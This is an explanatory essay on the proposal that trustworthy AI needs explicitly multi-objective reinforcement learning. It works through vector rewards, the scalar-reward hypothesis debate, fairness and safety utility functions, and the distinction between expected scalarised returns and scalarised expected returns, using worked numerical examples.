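# Multi-Objective Decision Making as a Design Principle for Trustworthy AI

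## The proposal and its origins

Multi-objective decision making is a field of computer science and operations research that deals with choices between conflicting goals, such as when a doctor wants a treatment that works but has few side effects. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, published in July 2021 by Mannion, Heintz and two colleagues, argued that an "explicitly multi-objective" approach is the correct way to ensure that AI is trustworthy. Under this approach, an AI system keeps safety, fairness, its assigned task and anything else that matters as separate quantities, and weighs them against each other when it decides. Systems that learn from rewards more commonly maximise a single number into which a designer has already combined all of these concerns.

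This short position paper contains no experiments. It was presented at the first Multi-Objective Decision Making workshop, held online from 14 to 16 July 2021. According to the workshop's site, MODeM 2021's *Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop* (2021), the organisers received ten submissions, promised single-blind peer review and put nine papers on the programme. Mannion and Vamplew were among the organisers. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of the paper's quality, and its case has to rest on its reasoning and on any evidence others have gathered.

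Mannion and colleagues organise that case around four questions:

1. Why does trustworthiness have to be a multi-objective problem?
2. How should designers specify the rewards of a trustworthy agent?
3. How should such an agent reason over several objectives?
4. Where should its preferences among them come from?

They state the thesis with varying strength. They call the multi-objective approach the "correct way" to get trustworthy AI in the abstract and "necessary" in the introduction, and in the conclusion they say they believe it can solve the problem. The claim of necessity is the hardest to defend, because one convincing example of a trustworthy agent that maximises a single number would refute it.

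### Rewards, vectors and utility

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and observes what has changed. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a policy by trial and error, guided by a reward at each step. A scalar reward is a single number that measures how well the agent is doing. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, a run of the task from start to finish, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

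*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually combine several concerns into one such number. Its eighteen authors include Mannion, Heintz and Vamplew. For a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, for example, the engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced at each step, and a small penalty for each step on which farmers get too little water. The agent trains on the total. If its behaviour looks wrong, the engineer changes the numbers and retrains it until the result is acceptable.

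Hayes and colleagues criticize this routine for five reasons. The engineer tries only a few of the possible combinations, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one. The engineer also has to guess at trade-offs that someone else, such as the government responsible for the reservoir, should decide. It is hard to explain a decision afterwards from a single total. Some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum. When people change their minds, someone has to retrain or update the agent.

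Their one direct comparison concerns a wet clutch, a car part whose piston should engage both quickly and smoothly. One group of engineers trained a controller on a scalar reward that implicitly covered both aims, and got acceptable results. A second group tried several ways of combining the two aims and found some better controllers. This supports the complaint about blind search, but it is weaker evidence for vector rewards themselves, because a more patient engineer with a scalar reward might have found the same controllers.

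A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, that the agent receives uncombined, so the return is also a vector. Mannion and colleagues use the example of electricity generation, where the vector **v** might hold fuel cost, emissions, noise and safety. The scores below, invented for illustration, are for three candidate power plant controllers. They range from 0 to 10, and higher is always better, so a high score on fuel cost means cheap fuel.

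| Controller | Fuel cost | Emissions | Noise | Safety | Total, equal weights | Total, fuel cost at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Controller A equals C on emissions and noise and beats it on fuel cost and safety, so there is no reason to pick C. The scores alone don't determine whether A or B is better, since A has cheaper fuel and B is cleaner and quieter. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

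To choose within the Pareto front the agent or its designer needs preferences, and a utility function is one way to write them down. It takes the whole vector and returns one number for how good the combination is:

v_u = u(**v**)

The simplest utility function is linear weighting. The designer gives each objective a fixed weight, multiplies and adds:

v_u = **w** · **v** = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

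B wins with equal weights of 0.25, and A wins with a weight of 0.7 on fuel cost and 0.1 on each of the others. Under either set of weights, the same number of points gained on fuel cost always makes up for a point lost on noise, however noisy the plant already is.

A non-linear utility function need not work like that. The designer could, for example, give noise very little weight until it is loud enough to cost neighbours sleep, and a great deal of weight beyond that level. For safety, Mannion and colleagues suggest thresholded lexicographic ordering, which satisfies the first objective up to a set level, then uses the next objective to choose among the remaining options.

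The value vector has two uses in their paper. A designer can use it to compare finished agents, as in the table. Hardly anyone would object to this, and it works even if each agent was trained on a scalar reward. The more contentious proposal is that the agent itself should receive the vector and consider all the objectives as it learns and acts.

### The European account of trustworthy AI

For the meaning of "trustworthy" the paper relies on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission appointed. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. As the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness has a social side as well as a technical one. The group named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy,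 prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which covers both transparency and the ability to explain decisions. From these it derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
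3. Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation suited to them.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and open to everyone, including people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations included, and does so sustainably.
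7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it has harmed can get redress.

The guidelines are not binding, but they inform the EU AI Act. *Recital 27* of the Act states that codes of conduct should build on them, and *Recital 7* states that the rules for high-risk systems should take them into account. The high-risk rules will start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028, after an amendment in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

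Mannion and colleagues call the seven requirements "in essence incommensurable objectives". Values are incommensurable when they share no common unit of measurement. People can often rank options that involve such values. For example, someone who cannot express the value of privacy in units of accuracy may still know which of two products to prefer. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equal either. The proposal can accommodate incommensurable values, and their existence is a large part of its appeal. Incomparable options would be harder to accommodate, because an agent with a utility function has to place every option on one scale.

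The step from requirements to objectives is less obvious than the paper makes it look, because the seven requirements probably do not turn into seven entries in a reward vector. The expert group was writing for organisations, about the whole life of a system, and its tool for applying the guidelines, finished in July 2020, was a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Some of the requirements do translate into numbers that an agent can affect. For example, a power plant's emissions and its risk of an accident both depend on what its controller does. But the controller's next action does not affect whether the operator offers redress to people it has harmed, and mostly does not affect the quality of the operator's data governance. Mannion and colleagues give accuracy against transparency as an example of a trade-off. That looks more like a choice between models that a developer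 makes before deployment, although they add that the right answer may differ from one instance to another. A more modest premise still holds, which is that several of the things that make a system trustworthy depend on its decisions, and those things can conflict.

### The 2018 argument about human-aligned AI

The core of the proposal is older than the European guidelines. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) asked how to constrain increasingly capable AI systems so that their behaviour remains beneficial to humanity. They surveyed the many sets of constraints that others had already proposed. Some come from utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by the total good it does, and some from duty-based ethics, which judges it by whether it respects obligations such as honesty.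 Others come from law, military rules of conduct, AI safety research and social norms.

Vamplew and colleagues found that these frameworks, though they disagree about a great deal, all require whoever follows them to consider several factors that may conflict. Duties conflict, for example, when an honest answer would hurt someone. A commander who obeys the laws of war has to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. Even a utilitarian, who in theory maximises only one quantity, has to add up benefits and harms of very different kinds that fall on different people.

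Their target was maximum expected utility, the standard model of rational choice in AI. An agent that follows it takes each available action *a*, multiplies the utility U of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Because U(o) is a single number, U must resolve any conflict between factors before the agent compares actions. Vamplew and colleagues proposed a multi-objective version in which utility stays a vector, with one entry per factor, and the agent chooses by a non-linear rule. For example, the agent could discard every action whose expected harm exceeds a limit and pick the most useful of the rest.

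They also conceded that each of the frameworks can be represented as a utility function, which lets critics ask why an agent should not simply maximise that function. They answered that maximum expected utility gives "insufficient support" for decisions of this kind, and that vectors with a non-linear rule overcome many of its limits. This argument is about how well a method works for the purpose, and it does not prove that one number could never be enough.

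### From alignment to trustworthiness

Only Vamplew worked on both papers. The 2021 paper keeps the vector, the non-linear choice and the aim of an agent that can adapt when people's preferences change. To achieve this aim, Mannion and colleagues suggest multi-policy learning, in which the agent learns a set of policies with different trade-offs and someone selects one later. If a new law shifts the balance between cost and emissions, the operator can switch to another policy without training a new one from scratch.

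The most visible addition is the list of European requirements, which replaces the broad goal of benefit to humanity with something closer to what a regulator might check. Among the more technical additions, Mannion and colleagues propose event-based rewards, which record only whether something happened (1) or did not (0) and leave the utility function to represent how bad it was. They distinguish expected scalarised returns (ESR), where one applies the utility function to each episode and then averages the results, from scalarised expected returns (SER), where one averages each objective across episodes before applying the utility function. They want agents in risky settings to consider the whole spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. They also say more about explanation, claiming that an agent that tracks each objective separately can report what it expected on each one and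 why it chose a particular compromise.

Nearly all of these additions also appear in the paper's list of future work, which includes guidelines for reward design, ways to identify events automatically, thorough studies comparing ESR with SER, algorithms that handle distributions of outcomes, and tests of multi-objective explanations against the best existing methods. The proposal was therefore largely a research programme in 2021, and its authors were fairly open about that.

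Later related papers make the claim with varying strength. *Scalar reward is not enough* (December 2021), a reply to four prominent researchers, again calls an explicitly multi-objective approach "necessary", here for responsible agent design, arguing that an agent in society has to adapt and be accountable to others. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues more cautiously write that scalar rewards "may be problematic" where values or stakeholders conflict, and present multi-objective rewards as a tool that can help. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), a technical paper on non-linear utility, cites the 2018 article for the view that multiple rewards and optimisation criteria enhance an agent's capacity to include ethical considerations explicitly, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they are necessary.

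### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for the 2021 thesis runs roughly as follows.

1. Trustworthiness involves several objectives that can conflict and have no common unit.
2. A scalar reward cannot represent those objectives adequately, so the agent needs a vector reward.
3. Linear weighting is too crude a way to choose among the objectives. The agent needs non-linear rules, and its designer has to decide whether the utility function applies to each episode or to long-run averages.
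4. Designers can specify the vector without inventing arbitrary magnitudes, for instance by recording events.
5. People's preferences over the objectives can supply the utility function, and the agent can adapt when those preferences change.
6. An agent of this kind can explain its decisions better than one that maximises a single number.

The claim that trustworthy AI requires a multi-objective approach depends most on the second premise. If a carefully built scalar reward can achieve the same result, the multi-objective approach may still be more convenient, but it is not the only way to design a trustworthy agent.

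## Do several objectives need more than one number?

The usual argument for vector rewards starts from the fact that linear weighting cannot select some reasonable compromises, whatever weights the designer picks. The 2018 article on human-aligned AI illustrates this with a care robot that has to balance a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Suppose the patient is reluctant to take a medicine and the robot has three options. The names and scores below are illustrative, and higher scores are better.

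| Option | Treatment compliance | Patient autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | 1.0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Persuade | 0.8 | 0.3 |

All three options are on the Pareto front. A designer might well want the robot to persuade, since this secures most of the treatment and leaves the patient some say. A simple non-linear rule gives that result by discarding any option that scores below 0.2 on autonomy, then choosing the remaining option with the highest compliance.

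Now let the designer use linear weighting instead, with a weight of *w* on compliance and 1 − *w* on autonomy. The totals are:

- Insist: *w*
- Defer: 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.5*w*
- Persuade: 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*

Persuading does at least as well as insisting only if *w* is 0.6 or less, and at least as well as deferring only if *w* is 0.7 or more, so no weight makes persuading the best choice. As the designer raises *w* from 0 to 1, the robot defers until *w* reaches two thirds and then insists. On a graph of the two scores, the point for persuading lies below the straight line between the other two, in a concave region of the Pareto front.

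### The mixture objection

A good reply to this example is that the robot could insist with 60% of patients and defer to the other 40%. Average compliance would then be 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and average autonomy would be 0.4. Persuading everyone gives the same compliance but only 0.3 autonomy, so the mixture is better, and it uses only the two options that linear weights can find.

The reply applies far beyond this case. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concluded that if an agent may choose at random between policies, it needs only mixtures of the policies found with linear weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the geometric reason. With randomisation, the achievable combinations of values form a solid with flat faces and no dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026)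 adds that with K objectives, an agent never needs to mix more than K non-random policies, as long as its utility rises when any objective improves.

Whether a mixture is an acceptable substitute depends on what people care about. If a power plant has a yearly emissions target, a clean day offsets a dirty one. But in the care home, 60 of 100 patients would have no say, and the robot's deference to the other 40 would not help them. So the example works only if each patient's treatment matters, not just the average. That means the designer has to apply the utility function to each episode (ESR), not to the averages (SER).

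Even then, the example only counts against linear weighting. A designer could give the robot a reward of 1 for persuading and 0 for anything else, and the robot would persuade every time. That requires the designer to know the answer in advance, but the designer could instead use a non-linear formula to calculate a single reward from the two scores. The robot would never have to see the scores.

### The case for a single number

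Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. If the hypothesis is right, any sensible set of preferences about safety, fairness and task performance can be expressed as a single scalar reward, even if that reward is hard to write down.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made the separate and bolder claim that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find them again and planning to decide where to hide them. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it discovered new openings without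 a separate objective for them. Silver and colleagues discussed multiple objectives only briefly. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk, and they treated multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

Sutton has apparently put it more strongly in person. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post for an AI safety forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that he told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after they gave a talk in 2015. His opponents are recalling this remark, and they don't give its context. One charitable reading is that an agent must eventually act, so it has to resolve the conflicts between its objectives somehow.

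Of these claims, only the reward hypothesis challenges the second premise of the 2021 argument. *Reward is enough* is about where intelligence comes from, and an agent could become very intelligent by maximising a single number and still not be trustworthy.

### The 2022 reply

*Scalar reward is not enough* is a 2022 journal article by Vamplew, Heintz, Mannion and nine others. Its theoretical case has three main parts.

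The care-robot problem is an instance of a general one, which is that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front. This affects common practice as well as theory. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of how developers train language models, methods that handle several objectives combine them into a calibrated weighted sum. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also objects that such sums let a gain in helpfulness offset a violation of safety, privacy or legal requirements that ought to be non-negotiable. This seems the more serious problem for trustworthiness, since mixing policies does not remove it.

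The reply also points out that no scalar can represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic order. An agent with a strict lexicographic order might compare options on safety first and consider task performance only when they tie. If safety and task performance both vary continuously, a single score would need a separate interval of numbers for every level of safety, to rank task performance within that level. No such score exists, because a continuous scale has more levels than the number line has separate intervals.

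This mathematical limit does not apply to every strict priority for safety over task performance. If safety comes in whole steps and task performance runs from 0 to 99, the score 100 × safety + task ranks all outcomes correctly when they are certain. The limit applies again when outcomes are uncertain, because the expected safety of a gamble can fall anywhere between the steps. A strict priority is also an odd goal, since the agent would give up all its usefulness for the slightest gain in safety. Designers can avoid this by setting a safety threshold above which further gains no longer take priority.

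Finally, the reply argues that scalar rewards are the special case, not the general one, because a scalar is a list with one entry and a method that works for lists of any length also works for scalars. That is true of the reward an agent receives, but an agent with a utility function still compares single numbers when it chooses. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge this in their post, explaining that a multi-objective agent converts the vector to a single number internally, after receiving it. The agent still gains information from the vector, since nobody can work out how noisy a power plant is from a total of 6.5.

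The post also concedes that a non-linear scalar reward can get around the limits of linear weights, but it describes several drawbacks. For example, an agent may have to maximise one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. The total on the second objective may pass the threshold and later fall back, so the designer can calculate the reward only when the episode ends. The agent gets zero at every earlier step, which makes learning slow. In an uncertain environment, the agent also has to observe its running totals, because the best action depends on them. And it can only optimise for utility per episode, even where averages across episodes matter instead. Most of these drawbacks concern how well the method works, so an engineer could accept them all and still hold that a scalar reward is possible.

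Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, come closer to proving that one number is not enough. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and define a goal as a ranking of all possible policies. They prove that if a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking, then so can a linear weighting of the original rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, a scalar Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, maximising the worst-performing objective, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. For example, an agent that tries to raise whichever of two totals is lower has to take account of both totals so far, and a Markov reward cannot depend on them.

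The proof assumes that the designer may not add running totals to the state and that the scalar reward must rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. A defender of scalar rewards could dispute either assumption. Skalse and Abate show that if only the best policy matters, a scalar reward is enough whenever that policy is not random and depends only on the current state. They sensibly require the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. But the title of their earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, is stronger than the theorem warrants, because Sutton's wording of the hypothesis does not require the reward to be Markov.

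### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a scalar reward can represent. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect gives the probabilities of different histories, and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness. Given any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
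2. Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

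The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function over whole histories. The fifth axiom makes it possible to divide that utility into rewards for single steps:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here *t* is a step, *h* is the history that follows it, and *r* is the reward. The theorem is that a scalar Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

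Bowling and colleagues discuss multiple objectives through the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept an earlier proof that vector Markov rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but add that every goal only a vector reward can express violates at least one of the axioms. So someone who says the taxi needs a vector reward should be able to name an axiom that the taxi's goal violates and defend violating it.

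Some violations are easy to defend, though independence is harder to give up. The threshold agent with its running totals breaks only the fifth axiom, and the designer can fix this by adding the totals to the state. Strict priority for safety breaks continuity, because no improvement in punctuality, however likely, makes up for even a tiny loss of expected safety. Such strictness is debatable, since people accept small risks whenever they take a taxi.

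### Limits on averages

Suppose the taxi has to save as much time as possible while its expected safety margin stays at zero or above. It has three ways of driving, again with invented numbers:

| Way of driving | Time saved (r₁) | Safety margin (r₂) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | 2 |

X is better than Y, because Y breaks the limit. A fair coin flip between X and Z averages (0.5, 1), and one between Y and Z averages (1.5, 0.5). Both averages respect the limit, and the mix with Y saves more time, so it is better. Adding the same chance of Z to both options has therefore reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate independence.

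*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an argument that would make this reversal irrational. Suppose the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it landed on Z's side, choosing X or Y makes no difference. Otherwise the choice is between X and Y, and X is better, so X does at least as well either way. A taxi that plans to use Y will also have a reason to change its plan if it sees that the coin didn't land on Z's side, which is awkward in a system that people have to rely on.

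The opposite answer is that the limit is a budget for the whole policy, so what happens on one side of the coin rightly affects what is acceptable on the other. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) defends such constraints with the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. The paper grants that having many drives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them. The budget causes the problem because the best policy under it may have to be random, such as foraging half the time, whereas every scalar reward has at least one optimal policy that is not random.

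In the taxi example, the best policy within the limit uses Y two thirds of the time and Z one third, which averages (2, 0) and saves twice as much time as X. If the taxi instead maximizes the scalar reward r₁ + λr₂, where λ is the weight on safety, Y scores 3 − λ, Z scores 2λ and X scores 1. If λ is below 1, the taxi always uses Y and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always uses Z and saves no time. If λ is exactly 1, Y, Z and every mixture of them score 2, so the reward doesn't favor the best proportion over any other.

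The budget answer seems right for a yearly emissions cap, because the effect on the atmosphere depends on the total. It also seems right for some kinds of fairness, such as equal error rates for two groups, which nobody can assess from a single decision. It is much less convincing for the taxi, because a passenger on a dangerous trip gains nothing from somebody else's very safe one.

This weakens the 2018 example as an argument for vector rewards. If every patient matters separately, the designer can apply a non-linear utility function to each case and give the robot the result as a scalar reward. The first four axioms hold, and keeping running totals satisfies the fifth. If only averages matter, a scalar reward may fail to pick out the right policy, but a mixture of insisting and deferring then beats persuading, which undermines the example. A limit on an average is a better argument for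 vector rewards. An engineer could try to meet such a limit with a weighted sum, raising the weight when the average worsens and lowering it when the average is well within the limit. But this requires measuring the limited quantity separately, which is much of what supporters of vector rewards want.

### Incommensurable or incomparable?

Mannion and colleagues also appeal to the idea that the requirements of trustworthiness are incommensurable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) offer some support for this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that, because of the completeness axiom, a scalar reward can only represent goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. They also argue that researchers should be more open to other ways of describing goals. However, they treat incomparability and incommensurability almost as one idea, while the philosopher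 they cite carefully separates them.

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang points out that incomparable items are always incommensurable, but that incommensurable items, which lack a common unit, may still be ranked. Justice and mercy, for example, plausibly have no common unit, but a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

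Completeness alone excludes only incomparable prospects. The first four axioms together produce the common scale. If some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, the odds of that gamble give B a numerical position between A and C. Chang therefore considers incommensurable values a problem for expected utility theory, which presupposes this kind of measurement. So Mannion and colleagues have a point against scalar rewards, because anyone who writes one has to set an exchange rate between, say, privacy and accuracy.

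The 2018 rule sets a limit on expected harm without needing a rate of exchange between harm and usefulness, so in that sense it can handle incommensurable values. But it still produces a total order, in which any two options are either ranked or tied, so it requires all options to be comparable.

*Incommensurable Values* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents a well-known argument against that assumption, using Joseph Raz's example of a person who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, which also seems wrong. The same test applies to the care robot. Someone who cannot say whether persuading or deferring is better would probably still be unable to decide after persuading's compliance score rose slightly to 0.81.

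Not everyone thinks such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome and others think it is merely vague which of the three ordinary relations holds. If the comparison is vague, a designer who uses a sharp utility function sets an arbitrary but perhaps harmless boundary between better and worse. If the options are incomparable or on a par, any total order misrepresents them, including one that the agent calculates from a vector.

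An agent can avoid the assumption by leaving the choice among policies to a person. It then only has to discard any policy that another beats on the Pareto test and present the rest unranked. The person may have no better grounds than the agent for choosing among these, but the designer doesn't have to build in a ranking that nobody can justify.

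## How an agent should choose among its objectives

When nobody is available to choose among the policies on the Pareto front, the agent needs a rule for choosing one. Mannion and colleagues recommend two non-linear rules, thresholded lexicographic ordering for safety and the generalised Gini index for fairness.

### A threshold for safety

Thresholded lexicographic ordering needs a threshold for every objective except the last. As *gTLO* (2022), a paper on a deep-learning version of the method, sets it out, the agent chooses an action roughly as follows:

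1. Estimate the return that each available action will bring on each objective.
2. Lower any estimate above its threshold to the threshold. Leave the last objective uncapped.
3. Compare the actions on the first objective and keep the best.
4. If several actions tie, compare those on the next objective, and so on.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied a version of this to cars. Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and its designer has set an invented threshold of 0.995 on the chance of avoiding a collision.

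| Action | Chance of no collision | After the cap | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.95 |
| Follow | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Crawl | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.30 |

The car rules out overtaking because its safety score is below the 0.995 threshold. Following and crawling both reach the threshold, so they count as equally safe, and the car follows because that is more punctual. Without the threshold, the car would crawl to gain an extra 0.002 in safety. If every action scored below 0.995, the threshold would have no effect and the car would take the safest action. The rule suits the event-based rewards that Mannion and colleagues propose, because the return for an event is then roughly the probability that it happens.

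The rule is harder to learn than to state. According to *gTLO*, the usual way of updating the estimates for each objective assumes that the agent will afterwards choose actions for that objective alone. The car could therefore judge overtaking as if it would then drive with the utmost caution, when it would actually try to arrive on time. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods are heuristics without guarantees and that some agents never reach their goal. The underlying problem is that the Bellman equation, which lets ordinary reinforcement learning break a long task into single steps, does not apply to these methods. They offer fixes and a new algorithm, but claim only that the algorithm has the potential to solve the theoretical problem.

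### An index for fairness

The generalised Gini index scores a list of people's utilities. It sorts them from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

GGI(**v**) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the utility of whoever is worst off. Mannion and colleagues take the index from *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020). They chose it because it rises when anyone gains and nobody loses, stays the same when people swap utilities, and rises when a better-off person gives some utility to a worse-off one without changing places with them.

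Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The unequal policy has the larger sum, 10 against 9. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person, the index reverses the order:

- (9, 1): 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 9 = 3.67
- (5, 4): 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 5 = 4.33

The result depends on the weight. At a weight of one half, the index would rank policies by their sum, and near 1 only the worst-off person would matter. In this example (5, 4) wins once the weight exceeds 4/7, so a designer who chose 0.55 would still get the unequal policy.

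Mannion and colleagues suggest calculating each stakeholder's utility from that person's own preferences and then applying the index. This assumes that different people's utilities can be measured on the same scale, a strong assumption for a paper that starts from incommensurable objectives. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this difficulty by using the geometric mean, which is 3 for (9, 1) and about 4.5 for (5, 4). Multiplying one person's utilities by ten would raise both scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

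A third policy might give the same two people 1 and 9. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person 5 on average, which looks better than (5, 4), but on every run one person gets 9 and the other gets 1.

### Before or after averaging

Whether the coin toss is fair depends on when the agent applies the utility function u. Let **G** be the vector return of one episode, and let E stand for the expected value:

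- Expected scalarised returns: ESR = E[u(**G**)]
- Scalarised expected returns: SER = u(E[**G**])

With the Gini index as the utility function u, the coin toss scores 3.67 under expected scalarised returns (ESR) and 5 under scalarised expected returns (SER). If u is linear, the two criteria always agree.

The difference between SER and ESR also matters for safety. A steady agent might commit one violation in every episode, while an erratic agent commits ten violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both average one violation per episode, so if they do equally well at their task, they score the same under SER. Their scores can differ under ESR, but which agent scores higher depends on the utility function. If one violation per episode is acceptable, the steady agent always passes and the erratic agent fails a tenth of the time. If a single violation makes an episode unacceptable,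 the erratic agent is better, because it passes nine tenths of the time and the steady agent never does.

Mannion and colleagues call ESR the correct criterion where safety is paramount, as in medical treatment, where the patient's utility comes from a single run of the policy. They suggest that SER may be most appropriate for fairness, as when a government repeatedly decides how to fund different sectors, because fairness then depends on what each sector receives over time.

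Other researchers disagree about fairness. Fan and colleagues favor ESR because without it a policy can count as fair while being unfair in every episode. In their example, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 1 and which gets nothing. They prefer a policy that always gives each person slightly less than 0.5. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fair treatment.

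The answer seems to depend on whether the same people are present in many episodes. Two departments that compete for a grant every year can take turns, which SER counts as fair, but two patients who each meet the system once can't take turns. Another reason to prefer SER is that it can be easier to optimize. Fan and colleagues proved that getting arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean is computationally intractable, whereas the policy with the best geometric mean of expected returns can be found efficiently. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that policies judged fair by the Gini index of expected returns stay within the set that linear weights can reach. So for fairness on average, the index mainly helps the agent choose within that set.

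Some problems need both criteria. *It's a matter of timescale* describes a simulated firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks over a 30-day month. The agent trained under ESR rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose around the limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, it protected the two more skilled workers and sacrificed the least experienced. An agent trained on daily, monthly and long-term exposure together sacrificed that worker even more, which the researchers take as a sign that the firm needs more staff or better protection. The unfairness does not come from SER alone, because the utility function in this small example added up the workers' scores without giving extra weight to the worst off.

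### Risk with a single objective

An agent that stores only expected rewards cannot distinguish a sure reward from a gamble with the same average. Mannion and colleagues compare an action that always yields a reward of 1.0 with one that yields 0 or 2.0 with equal probability. Both average 1.0, but a trustworthy agent should prefer the sure reward if safety and consistency matter.

This is a good argument against relying on averages, but it involves only one objective. An agent with the utility function u(x) = √x values the sure reward at 1 and the gamble at ½ × √2, or about 0.71, so it takes the sure reward. Economists have long described risk aversion this way. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls ESR "naturally risk-aware" because it maximises expected utility, as single-objective risk-aware methods do.

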